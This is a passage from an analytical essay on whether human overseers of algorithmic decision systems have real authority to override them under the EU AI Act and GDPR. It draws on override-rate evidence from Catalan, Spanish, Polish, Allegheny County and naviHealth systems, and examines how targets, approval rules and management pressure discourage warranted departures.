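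Passing the GDPR test does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act either. An experienced official might re-examine every refusal before it goes out, so no decision is solely automated. The agency could still breach Article 26(2) if it named someone else as overseer and that person lacked the necessary training or authority. Levitina notes that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for human decision-making. The AI Act lists some, and it also covers high-risk systems that take no decisions about individuals, such as those that help run a power grid.

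The GDPR and the AI Act also create different incentives. Under the GDPR, a company gains by claiming that a human decided, because the claim takes it outside Article 22. Levitina warns that the company may then also feel entitled not to tell people that a computer was involved. Under the AI Act, a deployer cannot escape Article 26(2) by adding a person to the process, because the duty depends on the system being high-risk. The deployer may still be tempted to appoint a token overseer because that is the cheapest way to appear to comply.

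The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus package, which Parliament was still discussing on 17 November 2026, according to Turki. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined the proposal for the European Trade Union Institute and applied it to the Amsterdam case on deactivated drivers. They concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

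The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would still matter whether a human's part in the decision is real. But companies that can rely on the contract exception would have less need to prove that their reviewers have authority, and courts would have fewer chances to explain what authority requires.

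## How often do overseers depart from outputs, and would more departures be better?

The Dutch data protection authority wants organisations to monitor their override rate, the share of a system's outputs that overseers depart from. A very low rate may mean that overseers lack practical freedom, or that the system is usually right. Several studies have found that people who overrule an algorithm tend to make its results worse.

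### Rates from two Spanish systems

Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that inmates will reoffend, reoffend violently, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their leave. Staff interview the inmate and record up to 43 risk factors, which the software turns into a low, medium or high risk level. About a hundred staff known as validators then decide whether that level is right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, a senior Catalan official, who estimated that validators agree with the tool in "95% of cases, if not more", which implies an override rate of 5% or less. But this was a spoken estimate, apparently from 2021, and Camps didn't say what period or how many assessments it covered.

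Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. An officer completes a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and the level determines what protection the police provide. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The article does not give the number of cases studied. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the same percentage. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

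I suspect that some of these figures repeat an early estimate, though police behaviour may have been remarkably stable for ten years. All the figures predate VioGén-2, the version for which Spain's security ministry issued a new police protocol in January 2025 (SES 2025).

The VioGén rate also covers only upward departures, because officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain. An officer who thinks the software has exaggerated the danger must leave the level unchanged, so the case looks like agreement. The rule is a sensible precaution when underestimating the risk could lead to an attack, but it gives officers only part of the power described in Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act. Martinez and colleagues also describe VioGén's algorithms as conventional statistics rather than AI, so the Act may not cover them at all, though officers face much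 the same choice between accepting and changing a result either way.

The rate was even lower in Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people, where officials changed fewer than one result in a hundred. *El Estado algorítmico*, a 2026 article that discusses both Spanish tools, concludes that human oversight under the AI Act is ineffective in practice. The article is based on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. It can show that earlier oversight was weak, but not that the new duty has failed, because no deployer has yet had to comply with Article 26(2).

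### Why a rate alone proves little

In a hypothetical example, two agencies each use an AI system that produces 1,000 outputs, and overseers at each agency depart from 50 of them. Agency A's system gets 100 cases wrong, while Agency B's gets 40 wrong.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Departures | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 40 |
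| Warranted departures | 40 | 35 |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 88% |
| Errors left in place | 60 | 5 |
| Correct outputs overruled | 10 | 15 |

Both agencies would report the same departure rate, but Agency A leaves 60 errors in place and Agency B only five. Checking only whether the departures were right would not help much, because Agency A does better by that measure, with 80% of its departures warranted against 70% at Agency B. Comparing the agencies also requires knowing how many of the outputs that overseers *followed* were wrong, which a log of overrides does not show.

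*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested RisCanvi's predictions against what happened to 1,881 people released in 2019. Within five years, 29% of them had returned to prison for a new crime. RisCanvi's predictions were right in 71.5% of cases, so roughly 535 were wrong. The tool failed to flag 84.3% of the reoffenders, and these made up most of the errors.

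If staff had departed from 5% of these predictions, they would have changed about 94. Even if every change had been correct, they would have caught fewer than one error in five. The calculation is rough because Camps's estimate covers other years and other kinds of risk, but a 5% rate is too low to have corrected most of the errors of a system this inaccurate.

Staff probably could not have spotted many of the 535 errors at the time, so the errors do not show that staff were too timid. Nobody can tell from an interview exactly who will commit a crime in the next five years. Carlos Castillo told El País (2021) that RisCanvi scored about 0.7 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A human given the same 43 items does about as well.

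The same difficulty affects the figures on VioGén. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low risk score. But the psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that only about one in ten thousand women who report violence is later killed. Because killings are so rare, a low score can be reasonable for nearly every woman who receives it even if a few are later killed. The 55 deaths therefore don't by themselves show that the software, or the officers who accepted its scores, judged the risk badly.

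In some cases, the warning signs were there. Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, went to the police in February 2018 to report threats from her husband. She had recordings of him talking about everyone ending up dead, and she said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter. The police report rated the risk as low. Partly for that reason, a judge refused to bar him from seeing the children, and seven months later he killed both of them. Given what was known that February, raising the risk level would arguably have been a warranted departure.

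For some outputs, nobody can say with confidence, even afterwards, whether they were wrong. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Whether an overseer is right to reject a ranking of job applicants as unfair may depend on which definition is used.

The number of errors also depends on how officials read the output. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, counts only a high score as a prediction of reoffending. On that basis, the full version of RisCanvi missed 81% of people who reoffended and wrongly flagged 6% of those who did not. An official report from 2014 counted medium scores as warnings too, and put the share of reoffenders the tool identified at 77%. AlgorithmWatch notes that more than four in five of those warnings were false alarms. The studies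 cover different years, versions and offences, but much of the gap probably comes from how they treat medium scores.

Individual overrides are a poor remedy for errors caused by a badly placed cut-off. Dribia recommended that experts review RisCanvi's cut-offs, which would correct in one step what staff would otherwise have to correct hundreds of times. VioGén's ratings also shifted in March 2019, when the number of cases rated high-risk almost doubled after a new version of the questionnaire came into use. An override rate from before that change is weak evidence of how officers behaved after it, since they were responding to different scores.

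Counting overrides can also miss the influence staff have earlier in the process. RisCanvi calculates risk from answers its users choose, so a psychologist who expects an inaccurate result could describe the inmate more favourably or more harshly, and the validator would then have nothing to override.

Some of the counted overrides have less effect than they should. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which Catalan staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole.

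### When an overseer will use the right

An illustrative model, not based on measurements, shows how an organisation can lower the override rate without removing the right to override. Let *p* be the probability the overseer assigns to an output being wrong. Departing from the output always imposes a burden *k*, such as the time needed to fill in a form. If the output was right, the overseer is also blamed for departing, which adds a burden *d*. Following the output imposes no burden if it was right, but the overseer bears blame *f* if it was wrong.

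The expected cost of departing is therefore *k* + (1 − *p*)*d*, and the expected cost of following is *pf*. An overseer who considers only these personal costs departs when departing is cheaper, which happens when

*p* > (*d* + *k*) / (*d* + *f*).

Suppose the caseworker in the employment agency would receive equal blame for either mistake, so *d* = *f* = 1, and that overriding takes no effort, so *k* = 0. The threshold is 0.5, and the caseworker overrides any refusal that seems more likely wrong than right. If the override form and lost time raise *k* to 0.4, the threshold becomes 0.7. A caseworker who is 60% sure that a claimant deserves the benefit now lets the refusal stand.

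If the agency hardly ever blames anyone for following the system, so that *f* falls to 0.25 while *k* stays at 0.4, the threshold becomes 1.12. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a caseworker who is certain that the refusal is wrong will not override it. The caseworker still has the formal authority to do so, and the agency has not changed the procedure or the software.

The threshold exceeds 1 whenever *k* is greater than *f*, whatever the value of *d*. An agency could therefore promise never to blame anyone for a mistaken override and still see no overrides, if caseworkers find filling in the form more burdensome than the consequences they face for a wrongful refusal. Real caseworkers also care about claimants, which gives them another reason to avoid following a wrong output and makes them more willing to depart. The model describes their decisions to the extent that personal consequences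 drive them.

The personal consequences of mistakes can also lead overseers to depart from outputs too often. With *d* = 0.25, *f* = 1 and *k* = 0, the threshold drops to 0.2, so an overseer would reject some outputs that they consider almost 80% likely to be right. The best threshold depends on how much each mistake harms other people. If wrongly refusing a benefit is worse than wrongly paying one, caseworkers should override some refusals that they consider less than 50% likely to be wrong.

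A high threshold for departing from outputs discourages the least certain departures first, so those that remain are more likely to be right. An office where people are afraid to override may therefore have an excellent record on the few overrides it makes, which can mislead a manager.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a similar problem in more depth. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a mistake is worse for the judge if the algorithm had recommended the opposite decision. One reason they give is that departures that go wrong attract audits and criticism, and another is that people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they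 measure it against a default.

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of *a* to jailing someone harmless, a loss of *b* to releasing someone who offends, and an extra personal loss of *e* if that release went against the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant only if the risk of an offence is at most *a* / (*a* + *b* + *e*). If *a* = *b* = 1 and *e* = 0, the judge accepts a risk of up to 50%. If *e* = 1, the limit falls to about 33%, and defendants with a risk between those two limits stay in jail even though the judge thinks they will probably not offend.

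In this version, someone who is certain that the algorithm is wrong still departs from it, because the extra cost arises only after a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost for every departure, right or wrong, which corresponds to *k* in the simpler model. A decision-maker may then follow a recommendation they know is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess find this less realistic for judges and doctors, but think it fits organisations that deliberately penalise every departure. A long override form also imposes a cost on every departure, whatever the form is for.

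They also prove that a recommendation can make decisions worse than no advice would, because the pressure to agree keeps the human from acting on what they know. One of their remedies is for the system to give no recommendation in borderline cases.

However, they also find that pressure to follow the algorithm may improve decisions when the decision-maker's priorities differ from the organisation's. Discouraging departures could in principle be useful if it mainly prevented bad ones, but whether it would be in practice depends on how good people's departures are.

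### Studies in which overruling made results worse

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers' use of a hiring test in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Fifteen companies had introduced the test for low-skilled service jobs, where many new workers soon leave. It rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they wanted. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. The economists then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant although a higher-rated one was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

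If the managers had mostly been using good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results. The study suggests that they were more often biased or mistaken. It provides less evidence about other qualities a manager might reasonably value in a worker, and none about whether the test was fair to the people it rated red.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached a similar conclusion about bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release far more people than others. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better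 than random.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. Compared with the rest, they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. A rule against overriding would have improved most judges' decisions but made the decisions of this 10% worse.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding the human tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination tended to do better than either when the human was better alone. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a more accurate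 model may lead to worse joint decisions.

That comparison is demanding. Humans with AI still did better on average than humans without it, and a deployer does not always know in advance whether the human or the system is more accurate. Participants in such experiments seldom answer to a manager or risk their careers, so the results mainly concern people's ability to recognise errors and are weak evidence of whether they would dare to act on them. But the results are a reason to expect that a smaller share of departures will be warranted as systems improve.

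### Studies in which people caught the errors

A fault in a real system gave researchers a rare chance to test that ability. Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool shows them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. For a time, a technical error made the tool show wrong scores in some cases, and nobody had told the workers.

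Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and evidently noticed when the score did not match that information.

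The study did not establish that the overrides made children safer. It treated the corrected score as the right answer, so it shows that people can notice a malfunction, but not that they can improve on a system that works as intended. Noticing malfunctions is still a large part of an overseer's role under the AI Act, and it would have been of little use if the hotline workers had been unable to set a score aside.

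The result also complicates the objection to approval rules, because these workers acted on their doubts even though they had to ask a supervisor. Some workers may still have let doubtful scores stand to avoid asking, so such a rule may do some harm.

A later experiment casts doubt on how far the bail study applies elsewhere. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, that received an algorithm's risk assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The assessments did not make cash bail decisions noticeably more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The algorithm's quality and the judge's skill vary from court to court, so neither study can settle how much a different deployer should trust its overseers.

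Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict violent reoffending with the help of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Singh and Castillo take the research to show that both laypeople and experts overestimate the risk, and that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method but can still overrule the model. This supports keeping the right to depart from the model's output, and using it with some restraint when departing would raise an inmate's assessed risk.

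### Equal treatment

If overseers depart freely from AI outputs, people in the same position may receive different decisions. A benefits claimant should not lose money because their file went to a strict caseworker instead of a generous one. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research in which American judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Some people would consider this proper regard for youth, while others would call it unequal treatment by age. Castillo Ocaranza, who co-wrote the RisCanvi study, regards consistency as one of the Catalan tool's strengths. He also reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials, so fewer departures might well improve inmates' chances.

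But equal treatment also means taking account of relevant differences. The claimant whose former employer wrote a letter explaining the gap in the work record is in a different position from one with no explanation. If the system cannot read the letter, it wrongly treats the two alike, and an override corrects the error.

Human discretion can also reduce inequality between groups. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the Allegheny hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

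An algorithm's consistency can also be more arbitrary than it looks. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models for RisCanvi, all about equally accurate on the data used to build them. For a randomly chosen person, two of these models gave the same result 91% of the time. For about 30% of people, mostly borderline cases, at least one model gave a different result from the others. An agency that applies one model to everyone is consistent, but a person near the cut-off might have received a different result if the agency had chosen another, equally reasonable model.

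Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk any of the models produces. This rule would resolve doubt in every inmate's favour, whereas individual overrides would help only those whose overseer happened to agree. It would not help with facts that none of the models use, such as the employer's letter.

### What the law should protect

A minimum override rate would be a poor legal requirement. An agency with a 5% quota could meet it by overriding correct outputs, and the bail study suggests that many such departures would be no better than chance. A maximum rate would be just as arbitrary because it would stop overseers from correcting a system that had started to malfunction. Article 26(2) is better read as protecting warranted departures, however many there are.

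On this reading, the evidence of bad overrides is mainly a reason to take the competence and training requirements of Article 26(2) seriously. A deployer whose overseers often overrule correct outputs can train them better, show them how their past departures turned out, or assign the task to someone else. Making every override burdensome is a cruder response, because it deters the hotline worker who has spotted a faulty score as well as the manager who has a hunch about an applicant.

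The law, however, has to protect departures that were reasonable on the information available at the time, even if they later prove wrong. A caseworker who is 70% sure that a refusal is wrong has good reason to override it, but will be mistaken in about three such cases out of ten. If the agency penalises those mistakes, the caseworker will override only when almost certain of an error, and some claimants will wrongly lose their benefits. The law need not protect a caseworker who overrides without opening the file.

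## What happens when managers discourage departures?

Managers can forbid overseers to depart from a system's outputs, or require them to get approval first. They can also leave the right in place but let staff know that using it is unwelcome. Sometimes overseers hold back without being told, because they expect managers to be displeased. Staff at Polish employment offices had the right to change a computer system's results but hardly ever did, although many of them thought poorly of the system.

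### The Polish profiling system

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's county employment offices sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help they could apply for. Profile I was for people the system rated most employable, profile II for those in the middle and profile III for those furthest from finding work. People in profile II had the widest choice, but those in profile I could still apply for some attractive help, such as a grant to start a business. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people in profile III could get none of the regular programmes, and that offices hardly ever ran the special ones reserved for them.

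An official called a client counsellor interviewed each person, using a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from data the office already held, such as age, education and length of unemployment. The counsellor chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. The software then converted the answers into points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and proposed a profile. Like VioGén, the system may have been too simple to count as AI under the Act.

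Some of the results needed correcting. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, though jobseekers often mentioned both. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that in most of the offices Poland's Supreme Audit Office inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. The labour ministry had also tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. A person near a boundary might therefore get their profile because of how the ministry wanted to divide its budget. Jobseekers had no right of appeal, so they depended on the counsellor to correct mistakes.

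The digital rights organisation Panoptykon (2016) criticised the system as opaque and discriminatory, and its campaign persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the Tribunal found some of the rules unconstitutional, mainly because the ministry had specified by regulation which personal data would be used, when only a statute could do so. Profiling ended in June 2019. The ruling did not depend on whether counsellors had been free to disagree with the software.

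### Why counsellors let the results stand

Ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. A later estimate still puts the share below 4%.

Satisfaction with the system is an unlikely explanation. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 employment offices, 54.1% found profiling too inflexible. They objected mostly to the closed list of services attached to each profile, so the survey does not prove that they thought the profiles themselves were wrong. But a counsellor who wanted to offer a service that the profile ruled out had a reason to change the profile.

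Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give several reasons for the counsellors' reluctance. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could later inspect. The software also displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a result when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This presented the right to change results partly as a guard against dishonest jobseekers, and gave counsellors little encouragement to use it to correct a faulty score.

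The ministry had no direct command over the employment offices, which belonged to county governments. It influenced counsellors through the law, the software and the handbook, which local managers had to turn into office practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe management as a "policy-intermediary" and attribute counsellors' reluctance to override the software partly to policy and organisation. AlgorithmWatch's survey *Automating Society* (2019) lists fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons for this reluctance, along with lack of time and a belief that the process was objective.

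Some managers may have banned changes, but there cannot have been a general ban if nearly half of all counsellors had made at least one change. The figures are more consistent with managers discouraging changes, though they are also consistent with counsellors choosing to correct only glaring mistakes.

Counsellors could also disagree with the software less openly, because they chose most of the answers it scored. When a homeless person's situation did not match any listed obstacle, some ticked the closest one, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the jobseeker's wishes.

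An office that discourages open overrides may therefore get hidden ones, which, unlike open ones, leave no written justification that anyone can check. The homeless jobseekers show the danger, since a counsellor's private judgment could shut them out of nearly all help.

Research on oversight has focused on mental habits such as automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that this neglects the setting in which caseworkers supervise a system, and identifies four kinds of influence in the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The distinction matters for Article 26(2) because training may help a counsellor who trusts the computer too much, but it will do little for one who already distrusts it and expects trouble for saying so.

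### Bans and approval rules

A ban on overriding the system is the easiest case to decide. If an agency tells its caseworkers never to override the system and gives nobody else the power to do so, no overseer can take the decision described in Article 14(4)(d). The agency then breaches Article 26(2) on both the narrow and broad readings of "authority".

The ban need not be in writing. A manager entitled to direct the caseworkers' work can take away their formal authority in a team meeting, even if the final decision is still theirs under the handbook. The narrow reading would cover this too, but an inspector who checked only the handbook and the software would miss it.

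Approval rules are harder to judge. For example, Allegheny County policy required an investigation of the child-protection hotline reports that the hotline's risk tool scored highest, unless a supervisor agreed to an exception. For other reports, the call worker recommended whether to investigate and a supervisor decided.

Under the county's approval rule, workers still disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time, the Associated Press reported in 2022, based on research at Carnegie Mellon University. This figure is not directly comparable with the Polish one, because the tool's score is not always a clear recommendation and the amount of disagreement depends on how researchers define it. But it suggests that requiring a supervisor's signature is not enough to explain an override rate as low as Poland's, where the national rules did not require counsellors to get one.

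One reason may be that supervisors in Allegheny also dealt with the other reports. A caseworker who disagrees with the system does not attract attention merely by bringing a case to a manager who sees every case, whereas each request to a manager who sees only proposed overrides marks the caseworker as someone who disagrees.

The narrow reading allows a rule that departures need approval if the approver is a qualified overseer, while the broad reading also requires that warranted requests be considered fairly. A manager who has approved none of the last 50 requests may have had good reason to refuse each one, but staff will probably conclude that further requests are pointless.

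An agency can also tell its staff to follow the system except in exceptional cases. The Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has done roughly this with a statistical tool that assesses how much support jobseekers need and recommends whether they should join a programme run by outside providers. Caseworkers remain formally responsible for the decision. Alexander Berman, Karl de Fine Licht and Vanja Carlsson, in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024), criticise the tool because it relies on a neural network whose workings are hard to interpret. A caseworker who has to explain why a case is exceptional may therefore not know what the tool has already taken into account.

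Such a rule would be acceptable on the narrow reading, because the caseworker keeps a power to depart. On the broad reading, whether it is acceptable depends largely on what "exceptional" means. The rule is sensible if the word means that the caseworker needs a reason specific to the jobseeker, such as an illness missing from the tool's data. But if it means that departures must be rare, the agency has in effect set a maximum override rate.

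### Signals from managers

Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the Allegheny hotline workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers described pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, and some believed the agency judged them partly by how often they disagreed. They still had the right to recommend a different course, and no rule limited how often they could do so.

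The workers also had a good reason to disagree with the score even when it contained no errors. The tool predicted whether a child was likely to be removed from home within two years, while the workers were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. A family with a long history of contact with the authorities might score high even though the latest call was trivial. A manager who treated every disagreement as a mistake would be judging workers' decisions about present safety against a prediction of later removal.

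Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues also interviewed hotline workers for their 2022 study of racial disparities. They found that the workers looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. These adjustments helped narrow the gap between Black and white children. Pressure to agree with the tool could have widened the gap again, although the study did not test this.

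On the narrow reading, a manager's remark about the number of overrides does not affect an overseer's authority, though it may bear on "necessary support". On the broad reading, the remark would affect authority if it would deter a reasonable person from making a warranted departure. Monthly criticism from the person who writes the overseer's appraisals might deter a reasonable person, but one comment from a manager with no influence over the overseer's career probably would not.

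This leaves managers free to criticise particular decisions. A supervisor can tell a caseworker that an override was wrong because the employer's letter was forged, and the caseworker will learn from it. But a caseworker who hears only that the team "has too many overrides" can't tell which ones were wrong, and the easiest response is to override less often, even when an override would be justified.

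The green warning in the Polish software lies somewhere in between. It was true, and a public office has good reason to record who changes a result. The AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, for at least six months in most cases. But the Polish warning covered only changes. It reminded counsellors that they might have to answer for disagreeing with the computer, but didn't mention responsibility for accepting a bad result. A neutral notice would have told them that the office recorded every decision and might review any of them.

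### Expected displeasure and loyalty to the employer

Overseers may also hold back when no manager has said anything. For the Polish counsellors, it was enough to know that the ministry could look, even if they had never met anyone it had reprimanded.

The narrow reading does not cover an overseer's fear of departing from an output, and the broad reading is hard to apply to it because the deployer may have done nothing to cause it. It would be unfair to hold an agency responsible for every nervous employee. The fairest test is probably whether a reasonable person in the overseer's position would expect a departure to count against them, given how the agency has behaved. Past reprimands would be relevant, and so would the "strongly hierarchical culture" that the Dutch data protection authority lists among the obstacles to human intervention. If the fear is unfounded but widespread, the agency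 can usually address it easily, for example by telling staff in writing that it expects them to override wrong results and then praising someone who does.

Some overseers follow their employer's wishes even when they are not afraid. The best evidence comes from an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

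Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

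The experiment shows that an employer's norms can strongly influence decisions even in a study, where no real manager is waiting for the result. A loan officer who has spent years avoiding bad loans may not think of fairness as part of the job unless the bank says it is. The interviews are only suggestive, because they involved volunteers, and the motives people report after a decision may differ from those they had at the time. Many participants may simply not have noticed that the AI was discriminating.

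Participants in the study did not risk a bad appraisal or dismissal by rejecting a recommendation, so the study cannot show how many of them would have given way to such a threat. It also does not show that fear of retaliation is unimportant elsewhere. The same company could have some employees who never think of overriding the system and others who want to but don't dare.

Loyalty of this kind is not obviously a lack of authority, even on the broad reading. A loan officer has practical freedom if they could reject a recommendation but follow it because they believe the bank would want them to. The bank may still have failed to provide the necessary training, particularly if it never explained that oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect applicants' fundamental rights. But the officer may lack authority if they are right that the bank would object to any override that costs it money.

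### The duty to follow instructions

Employers may generally tell their staff how to work. In Germany, section 106 of the Trade Regulation Code lets an employer determine the content, place and time of work at its reasonable discretion, within the limits of the contract, collective agreements and the law. A bank can therefore instruct its loan officers not to lend above a certain amount. The bank may object if an officer overrides the AI system merely because they dislike that policy, since the officer is not correcting a wrong output.

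Public officials usually have an even stricter duty. German civil servants must follow their superiors' instructions under the Civil Servant Status Act. If they doubt that an instruction is lawful, they must raise this with their immediate superior and then, if necessary, with the next one up. If the higher superior confirms the instruction, they must generally carry it out but are no longer personally responsible for its legality. They must still refuse if it would violate human dignity or if they can recognise that carrying it out would be an offence.

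Polish law sets out a similar procedure for local government employees, who included the staff of the county employment offices. An employee who believes that an order is unlawful or mistaken must tell the superior in writing, but must normally obey if the superior confirms the order in writing. A counsellor whose manager had forbidden changes to profiles could have objected under this rule, but could not simply have kept making them.

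The AI Act gives overseers no explicit right to disobey. But an EU regulation takes precedence over conflicting national law, so an agency cannot defend a ban on overrides by citing its employees' duty of obedience. That duty makes the agency's position worse, because an order to accept every output removes the formal authority of caseworkers who must obey it. The agency has then failed to assign oversight to people with that authority.

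Hierarchy is also defensible, because ministers and mayors answer to voters for what their officials do, and they could hardly do so if every caseworker were free to ignore them. A superior must be able to correct a caseworker who misreads the law, whether or not a computer is involved. The Act can allow such correction if the superior's instructions concern the legal rules or the facts of a case. For example, a manager may tell the caseworker in the employment agency that gaps of more than six months in a work record require documentary proof, and the caseworker must then apply that rule to the employer's letter.

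A manager may even take over the case, read the letter and decide to refuse the benefit. The manager is then acting as an overseer and must meet the conditions of Article 26(2). The situation is different if a manager who has not opened the file tells the caseworker to refuse the claim because the system recommended it. Both could have changed the result, but the manager made the decision without knowing the case and did not allow the caseworker, who knew it, to decide.

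## Do targets and workload take the override right away?

A performance target can reduce departures from AI outputs without a manager asking for fewer. Some employers set a target for the departures themselves, so an overseer scores worse for disagreeing with the system. More often the target is for volume or speed, and an overseer who checks outputs and overrides the wrong ones finishes fewer cases than a colleague who accepts everything.

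### A target on departures: naviHealth

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home and home care for patients leaving hospital. Many of them are on Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its program nH Predict predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), summarising an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep rehabilitation stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023.

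The 3% and 1% targets leave case managers little room. STAT's reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. For her, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. The company may have measured the average across a case manager's patients, which would be less strict. Twenty patients like Walter would have a combined 332 predicted days, so the 3% target would allow about ten extra days and the 1% target about three. Under the 1% target, a case manager who gave one patient another week would have to move others out earlier than predicted.

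The target measured how far a stay differed from the prediction, regardless of whether the patient was ready to leave. An extra week for someone with a serious infection counted the same as an unnecessary extra week.

Case managers also needed their superiors' agreement. STAT (2023) reports that in 2021, before the targets mentioned above, employees complained that superiors were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued for more time. The targets alone therefore cannot explain the low tolerance for departures.

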